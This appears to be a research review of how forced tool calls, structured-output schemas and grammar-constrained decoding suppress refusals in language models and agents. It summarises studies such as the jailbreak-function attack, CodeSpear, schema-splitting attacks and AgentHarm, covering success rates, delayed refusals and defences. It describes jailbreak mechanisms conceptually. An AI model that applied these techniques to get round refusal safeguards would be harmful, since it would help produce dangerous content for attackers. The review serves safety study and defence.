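Some attackers want only the text the model writes as a function's arguments, so the function need not do anything or even exist. The attacker describes a function whose argument would contain the harmful material, forces the model to call it, and reads the argument.

*The Dark Side of Function Calling* recounts a 2023 test of GPT-4 in which researchers passed harmful requests to three functions as arguments. They looked for harmful content in the model's final reply rather than in the arguments, and found none. Later informal experiments on a GPT-4 preview model checked the arguments. Forced calls produced ethnic stereotypes and advice on violence, although the same instructions in a system prompt usually failed. The method did not work for everything. For example, the model would not produce racial slurs, and it sometimes in effect refused within the call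 by filling the harmful field with unrelated text.

*The Dark Side of Function Calling* tested this systematically in 2024. The researchers put each of 50 harmful requests from AdvBench into the description of a "jailbreak function", then forced the model to call the function and fill in its argument. The user's message only asked for the call. GPT-4 judged whether the argument contained harmful material.

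With up to five attempts per request, the attack succeeded on 86% of requests with Gemini 1.5 Pro, 98% each with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 100% each with an earlier GPT-4 model, Claude 3 Sonnet and the open-weight Mixtral 8x7B. The average was 97%, which the paper reports as "over 90%". With a single attempt, the average was 85%.

The researchers proposed three causes. Safety training may have covered function arguments less thoroughly than chat replies, the user can compel the model to make the call, and providers' safety filters may not check calls. To test the first two, they repeated the attack with the model free to choose whether to call the function, and again with the function's text pasted into an ordinary chat message:

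| Model | Forced call | Model free to choose | Same text in a chat message |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 2% | 12% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98% | 34% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 86% | 32% | 4% |

Forcing made a large difference for all three models and accounts for nearly the whole effect in GPT-4o. Claude and Gemini also produced harmful arguments about a third of the time when they were free to decline, but almost never in chat, so the function-calling format itself seems to have weakened their refusals. This fits the researchers' idea about uneven safety training but doesn't prove it, because the models may have recognised the trick more easily in chat, where a pasted function description looks out of place.

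The experiment does not isolate the effect of forcing a call, because the function's description also used a fictional setting and told the model how the argument should begin, both standard jailbreak techniques. An existing attack that disguises requests as code, with no forced call, succeeded on 92% of requests with GPT-4o and 90% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With one attempt, the jailbreak function did worse on GPT-4o (80%) and equally well on Claude. Its advantage was much clearer on the other models.

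The evidence about filters comes from Gemini alone. Its API blocked 34% and 30% of requests that used two older jailbreaks, but none that used the jailbreak function. The researchers regarded the filter's failure to block these requests as a secondary cause, since a filter isn't part of the model.

Harmful tool-call arguments can also reach ordinary users. The researchers got GPT-4o to repeat the argument in its final reply for 96% of requests. They also built a custom chatbot on OpenAI's platform that worked this way and could be used without API access. It gave harmful answers to all 50 requests.

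A short warning restored many of the refusals. It told the model to check whether the function was safe and, if not, to put an apology in the argument. Placed at the end of the function's description, the warning cut the attack's success rate to 10% on the older GPT-4 model and to zero on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. When it was placed at the end of the user's message instead, half the attacks on GPT-4o still succeeded. These models could evidently refuse inside a forced call, but did so reliably only when told how. An attacker who writes the function's description will leave the warning out, so the provider would have to add it.

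The models in that test are now more than two years old, and Anthropic's newest models reject forced calls, but research on the attack has continued. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) presents a jailbreak for function-calling models that relies on simulated moderation traces. The defences it tests include a separate small model that screens each input and FCGuard, a protective system prompt written for function-calling attacks.

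### Formats that leave no room for a refusal

A mask can also enforce formats other than tool calls. Many providers let developers supply a schema for the whole reply, or the grammar of a programming language, so that the output is sure to parse. If the format excludes ordinary prose, the model cannot write an ordinary refusal.

Zhang, Lu and Li showed how much damage this can do with a format that has nothing harmful in it. Their attack, CodeSpear, asks a model for malicious code and uses constrained decoding to enforce a standard grammar, such as that of Python. Write $R$ for the set of refusals in prose and $L(G)$ for the outputs that the grammar $G$ accepts. The two sets have no member in common, so

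$$R \cap L(G) = \emptyset \quad \Rightarrow \quad \Pr(\text{reply} \in R) = 0$$

They tested ten models on four benchmarks. The grammar raised the attack success rate by more than 30 percentage points on average, compared with the same requests without a constraint. On models they ran themselves, the attack succeeded 81.82% of the time on average. On commercial models accessed through an API, such as GPT-5, the success rate rose by more than 40 percentage points. They counted an attack as successful if the code carried out even part of the malicious request, so not every success produced fully working malicious code.

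In the experiments on text prefills, openings that named the harmful topic worked far better than generic ones. But a Python grammar contains no information about the topic and still had a large effect, so removing the option to refuse can be enough, without any hint about what to write. The comparison with tool calls is limited because a model that must call some tool can often pick a harmless one, whereas someone who asks for malicious code and gets relevant code has most of what they wanted.

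The equation also covers only refusals written as ordinary prose. A model writing Python could put a refusal in a comment. Zhang, Lu and Li considered training models to do this but decided against it, because an attacker could switch to a grammar without comments.

Their own remedy, CodeShield, trains the model to write harmless code unrelated to the request when it can't refuse in prose. For each malicious request, the training data rank a refusal in prose above harmless code, and harmless code above harmful code. The harmless examples vary widely in structure, so a grammar that excluded them all would also exclude much of what a malicious program needs. After this training, CodeSpear succeeded less often than plain requests had before the training, and ordinary coding ability fell only slightly. For a forced tool call, the equivalent of the harmless code would be a harmless or empty call.

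An attacker can also put the attack in the output format. *When Grammar Guides the Attack* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the data plane, which is the prompt and the reply, from the control plane, which is the set of formatting rules behind them. Most safety checks apply to the data plane. But a schema can dictate the wording of part of a reply, so an attacker can use it to insert harmful text and then leave a later field open for the model to continue. This works much like a prefill, but through a setting that developers normally use for reliability, and it can take effect in the middle of a reply.

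The simpler version of this attack places the harmful text in the schema, where a basic check can find it. The stronger version splits the request between the prompt and the schema, so neither looks harmful alone. Zhang and colleagues tested 13 models on five benchmarks. The stronger version succeeded 94.3% to 99.5% of the time on leading models including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. When the researchers added a guard that inspected the prompt and the schema together, the attack still succeeded 75.8% of the time. By comparison, plain AdvBench requests to GPT-4o succeeded 1.1% of the time.

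These high rates reflect disguise as well as constraint. A model that receives a harmful request in pieces may not recognise it, and would then have no reason to refuse even if it could. The CodeSpear experiments are better evidence of the effect of constraint alone, because the malicious request in them was stated openly.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that a model's safety training cannot stop this kind of attack, because the mask acts on decoding. This is true of the text that the schema dictates, but the model writes the open field with its own probabilities and could still refuse there, as some models do after a harmful text prefill. CodeShield's results also suggest that training can help under a mask, at least when the attacker's format doesn't dictate content.

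All these attacks require control over the schema or grammar. An ordinary user of an application usually lacks that control, unless the application lets users define their own tools or output formats.

### Refusal fields

When OpenAI introduced structured output in August 2024, it announced that models could still refuse unsafe requests, and it added a separate field to its API's replies for the text of the refusal. A program can check this field before reading the expected data. OpenAI's current guide, *Structured outputs*, explains that the field exists because a refusal need not follow the developer's schema.

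A mask that enforced the schema from the first token would make such a refusal impossible, so OpenAI's system must let the model choose a refusal instead of the structured output, probably before the mask takes effect. The company doesn't describe how this works. Its examples show the field in structured answers to users, but they don't show whether a refusal can replace a call when the developer has set the tool choice to "required".

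The refusal field helps only if the model uses it. Zhang and colleagues successfully attacked GPT-5, among other models, through schemas more than a year after OpenAI announced that models could refuse in structured output. Their disguised requests may not have triggered a refusal.

A refusal field in the reply doesn't mean that the model can use it. In the vLLM logs about the weather in Boston, the refusal field was empty in both the ordinary answer and the forced call, as the request was harmless. But vLLM guarantees at least one tool call under "required", so any refusal would have had to be inside the call.

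Application builders can give a model a way to refuse within the required format. OpenAI warns that a model will try to fill in the schema even when the input is unrelated to it, and may invent values to do so. It suggests telling the model to return empty values or a particular sentence in such cases, and a builder could do the same for harmful requests. OpenAI's models fill in fields in the order the schema lists them, so putting a field for objections first would let the model object before it writes any other argument. The software would have to read that field before running the call.

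## How much does forcing the first call weaken refusals?

The most direct evidence comes from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful agent tasks. AgentHarm tested nine models in 2024 with and without a forced tool call. Forcing the call doubled or tripled the harm scores of the four Claude models, but two of them still refused almost as often. Harm scores can rise even when refusals stay almost as frequent, because an agent can refuse after it has started the task.

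### What AgentHarm measures

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly et al., 2025) contains 110 openly malicious tasks, ten in each of 11 categories such as fraud, harassment and cybercrime. Each task has four variants, 440 in all, because the instructions can be detailed or open-ended and can come with or without a hint that names the tool to call first. The tasks also have harmless counterparts on the same topics, which show how well a model performs when it has no reason to refuse.

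A task requires two to eight different tools, usually in a set order, because later calls depend on what earlier ones returned. All 104 tools are synthetic, so the benchmark can run harmful tasks safely. The email tool, for example, returns a confirmation but sends nothing. Using synthetic tools also makes the tasks less realistic, and easier than actual crimes.

The harm score comes from a checklist the researchers wrote for each task. Typical checks are whether the agent called the right tools in the right order or sent a message to the right address. A language model judges only narrow points, such as whether an email is on topic. An agent that passes some checks gets partial credit.

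A separate judge, GPT-4o, checks for messages that consist only of a refusal. It reads every message the agent wrote because Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed that some refusals come after several tools have run. A run can therefore count as a refusal and still have a harm score above zero.

The researchers used a plain agent loop in which the user sends only one request. The system prompt tells the agent to call all the tools it needs and ask no questions. This setup pushes the model towards acting even in the runs without an attack.

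### The results from 2024

The main test used 264 of the tasks. The researchers had no way to force calls on the Gemini and Llama models, so the forced results cover only models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral. "Free" means that the model could choose whether to call a tool:

| Model | Harm score, free | Harm score, forced | Refusals, free | Refusals, forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 11.1% | 33.9% | 83.7% | 63.3% |
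| Claude 3 Sonnet | 20.7% | 42.8% | 76.1% | 63.1% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 14.4% | 29.5% | 85.2% | 84.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.5% | 26.9% | 85.2% | 80.3% |
| GPT-4o | 48.4% | 57.7% | 48.9% | 40.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.5% | 68.4% | 22.0% | 15.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 62.2% | 63.2% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| Mistral Small 2 | 72.0% | 73.7% | 7.2% | 6.0% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 82.2% | 80.9% | 1.1% | 3.4% |

The last three models barely changed because they refused almost nothing to begin with. Mistral Large 2 refused about three of the 264 tasks when it was free to refuse. Differences of a point or two mean little, since each task accounts for about 0.4 percentage points and the 264 tasks are variants of only 66 base tasks.

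Comparisons between companies are also uncertain. As Andriushchenko and colleagues note, providers implement forced calls differently, so a larger effect on Claude could come from the model or from Anthropic's method of forcing.

The researchers compared forcing with a jailbreak template, a fixed piece of text wrapped around the request. They adapted the template from a chatbot attack and tuned it mostly on a single task. It was much more effective than forcing against most of the models. It raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's harm score from 13.5% to 68.7% and cut its refusals from 85.2% to 16.7%. For GPT-4o, harm rose to 72.7% and refusals fell to 13.6%. Agents that complied also did the tasks competently. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet didn't refuse, it scored 81.9%, compared with 82.0% on the harmless tasks.

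Claude 3 Haiku was an exception. The template lowered its harm score to 6.6% and raised its refusals to 90.5%, whereas forcing tripled the harm score. One possible reason is that a model can learn to recognise the wording of a jailbreak, which a forced call doesn't have.

### Why harm can double while refusals stay the same

Forcing a call cut Claude 3 Opus's refusals by only about two tasks, from 225 to 223 of the 264, yet its harm score doubled. A little arithmetic shows where the extra harm came from. Let $r$ be the share of runs that the judge labelled as refusals, $n$ the average harm score of the other runs, and $q$ the average harm score of the refused runs. The overall harm score $H$ is then

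$$H = (1-r)\,n + r\,q$$

Andriushchenko and colleagues published every term except $q$, which follows from the rest:

$$q = \frac{H - (1-r)\,n}{r}$$

Without a forced call, the runs Claude 3 Opus didn't refuse scored 72.2% on average, so the average score of the runs it did refuse was $q = (14.4 - 0.148 \times 72.2)/0.852$, or about 4%. With a forced call, the runs it didn't refuse scored 84.0%, so $q = (29.5 - 0.155 \times 84.0)/0.845$, or about 20%. With the forced call, the model refused nearly as often but had completed about five times as much of the task by the time it refused.

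The same calculation works for the other models that refused often enough for the result to mean something:

| Model | Harm score within refused runs, free | With a forced call | With the template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1% | 12% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 2% | 21% | 2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4% | 20% | 2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 12% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 17% | 0% |

With the template, a model either refuses before doing anything significant or carries out the task, whereas many runs with a forced call end in a refusal after the model has done part of the task.

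Forcing also turned some refusals into full compliance, which accounted for more of the added harm in some models than in others. Claude 3 Opus's harm score rose by 15.1 points, of which 12.8 came from runs that still counted as refusals. Claude 3 Haiku's rose by 22.8 points, of which only 6.3 came from refused runs. Most of the rest came from tasks that Haiku no longer refused.

The pattern held on 132 further tasks that the researchers keep private so that no model can train on them. On these tasks, forcing raised Claude 3 Opus's refusals from 66.7% to 77.3%, but its harm score also rose, from 15.8% to 25.8%. The higher refusal rate did not mean the model was safer, because the harm score within its refused runs rose from about 8% to about 21%. The four other models in the table above showed the same kind of rise.

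Independent results support the low starting point. Princeton's *AgentHarm Benchmark* leaderboard gives unforced results for six models. The harm score within refused runs, calculated with the same formula, is below 1% for OpenAI's o1 and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and about 6% for a later GPT-4o. So when a model isn't forced to call a tool, its refusal usually comes early enough to prevent nearly all of the task.

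*AgentHarm* does not specify whether a tool call was forced on every turn or only on the first, but the refusals are strong evidence that it was only the first. Claude writes no text before a forced call, and according to *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, the judge reads only the text of the agent's messages. If every turn had been a forced call, the judge would have found almost no refusals, but it found them in about 223 of Claude 3 Opus's 264 runs.

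It follows that every refusal in those forced runs was a delayed refusal, made in the second message at the earliest.

### What the partial credit was for

An average of 20% within refused runs could mean that nearly every run passed one check in five and then stopped. It could also mean something far worse, that one run in five finished the whole task and objected at the end, while the others achieved nothing. The published averages can't distinguish between these cases.

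The checks also vary in how much harm they represent. Andriushchenko and colleagues printed the scoring code for several tasks. One task, about harassing a named person, has seven checks. One of them tests whether the agent sent an email to that person's address, but none covers what the email contains. If the checks count equally, a model that was forced to call the email tool and wrote something friendly would score about 14%, the same as a model that sent a real threat and then refused to go on.

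In a fraud task about forged documents, by contrast, an agent that ran the opening search and then refused would fail at least three of the four checks. Its low score would be accurate, because the search alone does little damage.

Models sometimes respond to a harmful task with harmless content. Andriushchenko and colleagues saw GPT-4o write a post discouraging self-harm when the task was to encourage it and, after an initial tool call, send a respectful message when the task called for an abusive one. These responses are effectively refusals, but the judge wouldn't normally label them that way because the agent never declined in words. They may partly explain why GPT-4o's score on runs not labeled as refusals fell from 90.1% to 85.4% with forced calls. On the Princeton leaderboard, o1 has a wider gap without forced calls, scoring 54.9% on the harmful tasks it didn't refuse and 81.2% on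 the harmless ones.

AgentHarm's design probably makes forcing look somewhat more effective than it would be in a typical application. Each agent has only the two to eight tools chosen for its task, so a model that must call a tool rarely has a neutral option, such as one for asking the user a question. In half of the tasks, the request also names the first tool to call. A model with fifty general-purpose tools would have more harmless calls to choose from. *AgentHarm* has no separate results for the stricter setting that forces a call to a particular function.

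### Supplying the next step in words

An outsider can also start an agent off with ordinary text. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), at the AI evaluation organisation METR, did this for convenience in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. They wanted to know whether agents built on GPT-4 and Claude could do things like set up servers or trick someone into giving up a password. Refusals got in the way, because the study was testing ability rather than willingness.

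When an agent refused, a human overseer replaced the refusal with a sentence announcing that the agent would plan the task, then let the model continue. According to Kinniment and colleagues, this was "usually sufficient to stop the model from refusing further". The replacement sentences were formulaic and contained no information about the task.

This was a text prefill in the middle of an agent run. It is weak evidence by current standards, because Kinniment and colleagues weren't testing the method and give no success rate for it, and the models are now more than three years old. The one count they report suggests a limit. In a phishing exercise against a volunteer, the overseers had to step in ten times, for about 6% of the agent's actions. The agent handed parts of its work to new copies of the model with empty histories, so a copy could refuse even after an overseer had overridden an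 earlier refusal.

Ordinary users can suggest a first step by naming a tool in the request, as AgentHarm's hints do. *When Refusals Fail* tested GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, on all four variants of the tasks, and the model refused least often when the request included both the hint and detailed instructions. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) added the hints to an automated attack that spreads a harmful task over several messages. The hints raised the AgentHarm score by 8.5% on average. The attack's success rate rose for some models and fell for others, partly because some models completed steps from their own knowledge without calling a tool.

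A hint gives the model useful information as well as pushing it to comply, so a higher score after a hint doesn't necessarily mean a weaker refusal. Forcing a call without specifying the tool adds no such information, so AgentHarm's comparison of free and forced calls is the better test of refusal.

### When agents refuse if nothing is forced

When agents are free to refuse, they usually do so at the first call. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026) tested models that control a robot arm on household tasks that could hurt someone or damage property. Of the refusals that kept everyone safe, 88% came at the first call, before the arm had moved. Forcing the first call therefore stops agents from refusing at the point where most refusals would otherwise occur.

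Some delayed refusals happen even without forcing, and the AgentHarm averages imply a minimum number. A run that executes nothing scores essentially zero, and no run can score above 100%, so the share of runs with a delayed refusal must be at least $r\,q$. Without forcing, that is 3.7% of runs, or about ten tasks, for Claude 3 Opus, and about six tasks for GPT-4o. The true numbers are probably several times higher, because few of these runs would have scored 100%.

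*When Refusals Fail* reports immediate and delayed refusals separately. The researchers ran the easiest AgentHarm variants on four models and padded the context with up to 200,000 tokens of other text to imitate an agent with a long history. Delayed refusals made up a small percentage of the total, but their share grew as the context got longer, most clearly for xAI's Grok 4 Fast. The researchers suggest that a long context makes a model worse at recognizing harm early, so it refuses only once a later step makes the harm obvious.

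That explanation is plausible, but the padding also made the models worse at harmless tasks. Grok 4 Fast's score on those tasks fell to zero at 200,000 tokens, so at that length the model could hardly do anything, harmful or otherwise. GPT-4.1-nano's refusals rose instead, from about 5% to about 40%, while its score on harmless tasks halved. The researchers doubt that safety training caused the extra refusals. The result for moderate lengths is more useful, since the models could still do their jobs there and real agents often work with tens of thousands of tokens of history.

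### How to score a refusal that comes late

Evaluators disagree about how to count a late refusal. AgentHarm counts a run as refused no matter how late the refusal comes, which is defensible as long as readers look at the harm score as well as the refusal rate.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November with the company's first open-weight model, takes the opposite approach in one of its tests. A second model plays a malicious user, who begins with a legitimate request and works towards a harmful goal over as many as 15 turns. It also makes up the results of the tool calls. A judge grades the whole run three times on a scale from 1 to 10, and a median of 5 or more counts as a failure. The agent can fail by taking a concrete step towards the harmful goal, even if it refuses afterwards.

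By this standard, Beam failed in 14.5% of runs. The other models ranged from 4.4% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to 52.7% for the older DeepSeek V4 Flash, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B failed in 47.0%. These runs tested pressure from a persistent user, not forced calls, so the figures aren't comparable with AgentHarm's, but the scoring rule is still relevant. A run with a harmful step followed by a refusal would count as a refusal in AgentHarm but could count as a failure under Reflection AI's rule.

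Reflection AI's rule suits actions that can't be undone better, but it depends on what the judge counts as a step towards harm. A strict judge could count a web search that any curious person might run, and so fail an agent that looked something up, understood what the user wanted and stopped. When a task's purpose isn't clear at the start, a careful agent should do roughly that.

Evaluators would avoid most of this trouble by reporting three groups of runs: those in which the agent refused before any call, those in which it refused after at least one executed call, and those in which it never refused. For the second group, they would also record whether a call with real consequences, such as sending a message, making a payment or deleting a file, was executed before the refusal. When the first call is forced, the first group is empty by design, and the most important figure is how many runs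 in the second group had such consequences.

Refusal rates depend on what the judge counts as a refusal, and judges differ. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* uses a version of AgentHarm's judge that accepts subtler refusals than the original, including a short message that merely steers towards positive topics. In *When Refusals Fail*, a small judge model missed many of GPT-5's refusals because GPT-5 tended to offer a harmless alternative instead of refusing outright. The researchers had to use a stronger judge with stricter instructions for GPT-5. Differences of a few percentage points between refusal rates from different studies therefore mean little.

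### The gap since 2024

Few published tests of models released in 2025 or 2026 force the first call on harmful agent tasks. The newest model on the Princeton leaderboard dates from December 2024, and all its results were obtained without forcing a call. More recent studies address the question only indirectly. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* uses AgentHarm's tasks, but it only asks models to use tools, in three different wordings, so they can still decline. *Behavior Beyond Text* examines a single call that the model writes, without executing it. This can detect a model that acts when it should refuse, but not a refusal that comes two calls later.

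The 2024 figures describe older models and may overstate or understate the effect on current ones. Newer models have had more safety training, some of it specifically for agents. Many also reason before they act, and a forced call can prevent that reasoning. Anthropic's newest models reject forced calls, so nobody can repeat the test on them through the public API. Researchers can still run it on OpenAI's models, and on open-weight models using software such as vLLM.

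## Do models refuse less with tools even when nothing is forced?

Models refuse harmful requests less often when they have tools, even if they are free to answer in prose. The drop ranges from a few percentage points to more than 80, depending on the model and the test. Forcing therefore doesn't explain all of the weakness of agents, and the order of tokens may not either.

### AgentHarm's tasks in chat

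Andriushchenko and colleagues rewrote 76 of AgentHarm's 110 tasks so that a chatbot could complete them in one reply without tools. They left out self-harm, terrorism and violence. They then compared refusals of the two versions, with no forced calls:

| Model | Refusals in chat | Refusals as an agent | In chat, with the jailbreak template | As an agent, with the template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.7% | 50.0% | 31.8% | 9.1% |
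| Claude 3 Haiku | 88.6% | 81.8% | 72.7% | 90.9% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 93.2% | 86.4% | 100% | 68.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.5% | 88.6% | 72.7% | 29.5% |

All four models refused plain requests more often in chat than with tools. But every percentage in the table matches a whole number out of 44, so the comparison probably used 44 tasks. If so, each Claude model refused only three more tasks in chat, and GPT-4o refused ten more. The template widened the gap for Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and reversed it for Claude 3 Haiku.

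Andriushchenko and colleagues suggest that refusal training may have focused on chat and sometimes fails to transfer to agents. The wording could also matter, since asking for the text of a threatening message differs somewhat from asking an agent to send one.

*Applying Refusal-Vector Ablation to Llama 3.1 70B Agents* (2024) found a much larger gap using the same system message in both settings. Llama 3.1 70B refused all 28 harmful requests in chat, but with tools it refused 7 and completed 18. This set is also small, and the comparison doesn't show which part of the tool setup caused the difference.

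### Showing the model its tools

In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues gave AgentHarm's requests to eight open-weight models under five conditions, adding the parts of the tool setup one at a time. In the first condition, plain chat, the model had no tools and was asked to answer in prose. The second added a system prompt that described the model as an autonomous assistant with tools, though it still had none.

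In the next two conditions, the model could see the functions needed for the harmful task, along with seven general ones such as email and web search. The user's message still asked for an answer in prose. The two conditions differed only in whether the system prompt urged the model to make calls. In the last condition, the user told the model to carry out the task with the tools. These are the refusal rates:

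| Model | Chat | Agent prompt, no tools | Tools visible | Tools visible, calls urged | Told to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 99.0% | 78.7% | 74.4% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 73.0% | 29.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 39.5% | 9.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 71.5% | 64.2% | 60.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5% | 80.6% | 64.2% | 53.5% | 45.4% |
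| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 85.0% | 78.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 92.1% | 85.7% | 79.1% | 67.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 82.6% | 79.4% |

Refusal rates fell by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points from chat to the last condition. Describing the model as an agent had no consistent effect. Showing the model the tools accounted for 23% to 62% of the total fall, or 35% to 88% when the system prompt also urged tool calls. The 23% to 62% range is better evidence for the effect of the tools, because the system prompt that urged calls conflicted with the user's instructions.

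A model's refusal rate in chat was a poor predictor of its refusal rate with tools. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-12B both refused about 94% of requests in chat. When told to use tools, Llama refused 9.6% and Gemma refused 78.0%.

The drop may be somewhat exaggerated, because AgentHarm's requests ask for actions that a chatbot can't take. In plain chat, the models also refused 23% to 61% of the harmless versions of the tasks, counted the same way, so some of their refusals of harmful tasks may have had more to do with the missing tools than with harm. The drop could also be understated. With tools visible, Rodríguez and colleagues measured compliance by whether the model called the relevant function, so they may have missed harmful answers in prose.

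These figures cover a single exchange. When the researchers ran whole tasks over several turns, the share of runs that ended in a refusal differed from the single-exchange rate by about 6 percentage points on average, in no consistent direction. Llama-3.1-8B was the exception. It refused in 7.5% of single exchanges, but 31.6% of its multi-turn runs ended in a refusal. Some of those extra refusals could have come after the first turn, since the multi-turn measure counts how a run ends.

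### A higher threshold for refusing

A model with tools might refuse less because it no longer recognises the request as harmful. Rodríguez and colleagues tested this using the model's activations just before it wrote its first token. They subtracted the average activations for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones to get a harm direction. A request's harm reading is how far its activations lie along that direction.

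The direction found in chat still separated harmful from harmless requests in the tool setting, with an AUC of 0.76 to 0.91. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

In all eight models, the harm reading at which the model refused half the time was higher with tools than in chat. In chat, most of the models refused nearly every request, including those with low harm readings. With tools, they mostly complied with requests up to a certain reading and mostly refused those above it. Among the third of requests with the lowest readings, refusal rates in the two settings differed by 43 to 98 percentage points.

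Tools shifted the harm readings, but they shifted the activations just as much along randomly chosen directions. So the tool setup seems to change the model's internal state broadly, without specifically hiding the harm.

A model may not use a signal that researchers can read in it. Some evidence suggests that models rely on partly different neurons for chat and tool requests. In the seven models with a standard architecture, switching off the neurons that contributed most to the harm signal in one setting weakened the signal there more than switching off the top contributors from the other setting. Safety training on chat might therefore strengthen parts of the model that it uses less for tool requests. The researchers could not tell at which stage of training the difference arose.

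Refusals with tools were also easier to break. For each model, the researchers took 8 to 12 requests that it refused both in chat and with tools, then searched for a string of characters that would make it comply. Within 40 steps, the search broke all of Llama-3.1-70B's refusals with tools and none in chat. It broke 92% of Qwen3-8B's refusals with tools and 25% in chat. For the two Gemma models, it broke 20% and 25% with tools and none in chat. The comparison isn't exact because the search targeted an affirmative opening in chat but the harmful call itself with tools.

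### Requests refused in chat and carried out with tools

*Behavior Beyond Text*, by Gupta, Saha and colleagues, compares how models respond to the same request in chat and with tools. Its 2,304 prompts cover finance, healthcare, education and law, and half of them are harmless. Each request comes in three versions: plain chat, ordinary tool use, and tool use with added pressure or jailbreak-style wording. Twenty fixed rules determine whether a tool call is unsafe, such as when it asks for protected data or leaves out a required approval.

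The main measure is the share of requests refused in chat that lead to an unsafe call with tools:

$$\Delta = \frac{\text{number refused in chat and followed by an unsafe call with tools}}{\text{number refused in chat}}$$

A low refusal rate in chat can't by itself raise or lower this number. The table gives the results for ordinary tool use. Its last two columns concern the refusal direction, which is explained below.

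| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call, among those refused | AUC of refusal signal | Unsafe calls reversed by restoring signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 0.81 | 24% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 0.76 | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 0.86 | 13% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 0.79 | 90% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 0.77 | 34% |

Command R 7B looks safest largely because it seldom uses tools. It called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. Among harmful requests that led to a tool call, the share that led to an unsafe one ranged from 73% to 100% across the five models.

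Added pressure raised the share for Qwen3-14B from 52% to 66% but made little difference for most other models, so most of the problem was already present with ordinary tool prompts. Compared with a neutral system prompt, one with safety reminders lowered the share for every model, from 25% to 3% for Gemma-3-27B but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B.

This design doesn't isolate the tools as well as the five conditions above. The tool versions of the prompts name specific tools and the chat versions don't, so the wording changes along with the setting, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge. Llama's results also varied between the study's experiments. It made unsafe calls on 29% of harmful prompts in one and 61% in another.

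### What the refusal direction explains

Gupta and colleagues calculated a refusal direction $\hat{r}$ from chat prompts, by the same subtraction that Rodríguez and colleagues used for harm:

$$\hat{r} = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}} \rVert}, \qquad a = h \cdot \hat{r}$$

Here each $\mu$ is an average of activations, $h$ is the model's activation on a particular prompt, and $a$ is the strength of the refusal signal. In four of the five models, all but Llama, the signal was weaker with tools than in chat.

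A weak signal predicted unsafe calls in all five models, with an AUC of 0.76 to 0.86. That means if one prompt led to an unsafe call and another didn't, the first had the weaker signal about four times in five. This doesn't prove that the weak signal caused the call, because a request that seems only mildly harmful would tend to produce both a weak signal and a call.

To test causation, the researchers took a run with tools and reset the signal to its value in the matching chat run:

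$$h' = h_{\text{tool}} + (a_{\text{chat}} - a_{\text{tool}})\,\hat{r}$$

The weaker signal does not appear to be the whole explanation, because only 13% to 34% of the unsafe calls disappeared in four models. Gemma lost 90%, but it had made unsafe calls on only 13% of the prompts. The signal seems to affect whether a model calls a tool much more than how safe the call is. In most cases where an unsafe call disappeared, the model made no call at all rather than a safer one. When the models still called a tool, 80% to 96% of the results were unsafe.

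Restoring one number at one layer may be too small a change, because refusal could also depend on other directions, other layers or activations at other tokens. The direction itself may also not be a true refusal direction. Removing a true one should make a model refuse less, as happened in Command R, Mistral and Llama, but Qwen's refusals in chat rose from 78% to 94%, and Gemma's also rose. The researchers had built the direction from harmful and harmless requests, and it was similar but not identical to one built from refused and accepted requests.

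The random-direction test by Rodríguez and colleagues also suggests caution, because if tools change activations broadly, a drop along the refusal direction may be part of a general shift. Both studies still point to a gap between recognising harm and acting on that recognition, and neither found that a weaker harm signal explains most of the unsafe calls.

### Larger and newer models

Studies of commercial models show the same tendency, usually with smaller drops. *Tool-Framing Bypasses LLM Safety*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, used 1,040 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair had the same harmful purpose, but one stated the request directly and the other expressed it as tool operations. With the tool version, refusals fell from 80.7% to 69.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 76.9% to 46.3% for DeepSeek-Chat and from 85.2% to 45.0% for GPT-OSS-20B.

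Fraud and discrimination were much easier to present this way than hate speech, which stays recognisable in any format. The reframing breaks a harmful aim into operations that look legitimate, so some of the drop in refusals probably comes from hiding the aim rather than from the tools themselves.

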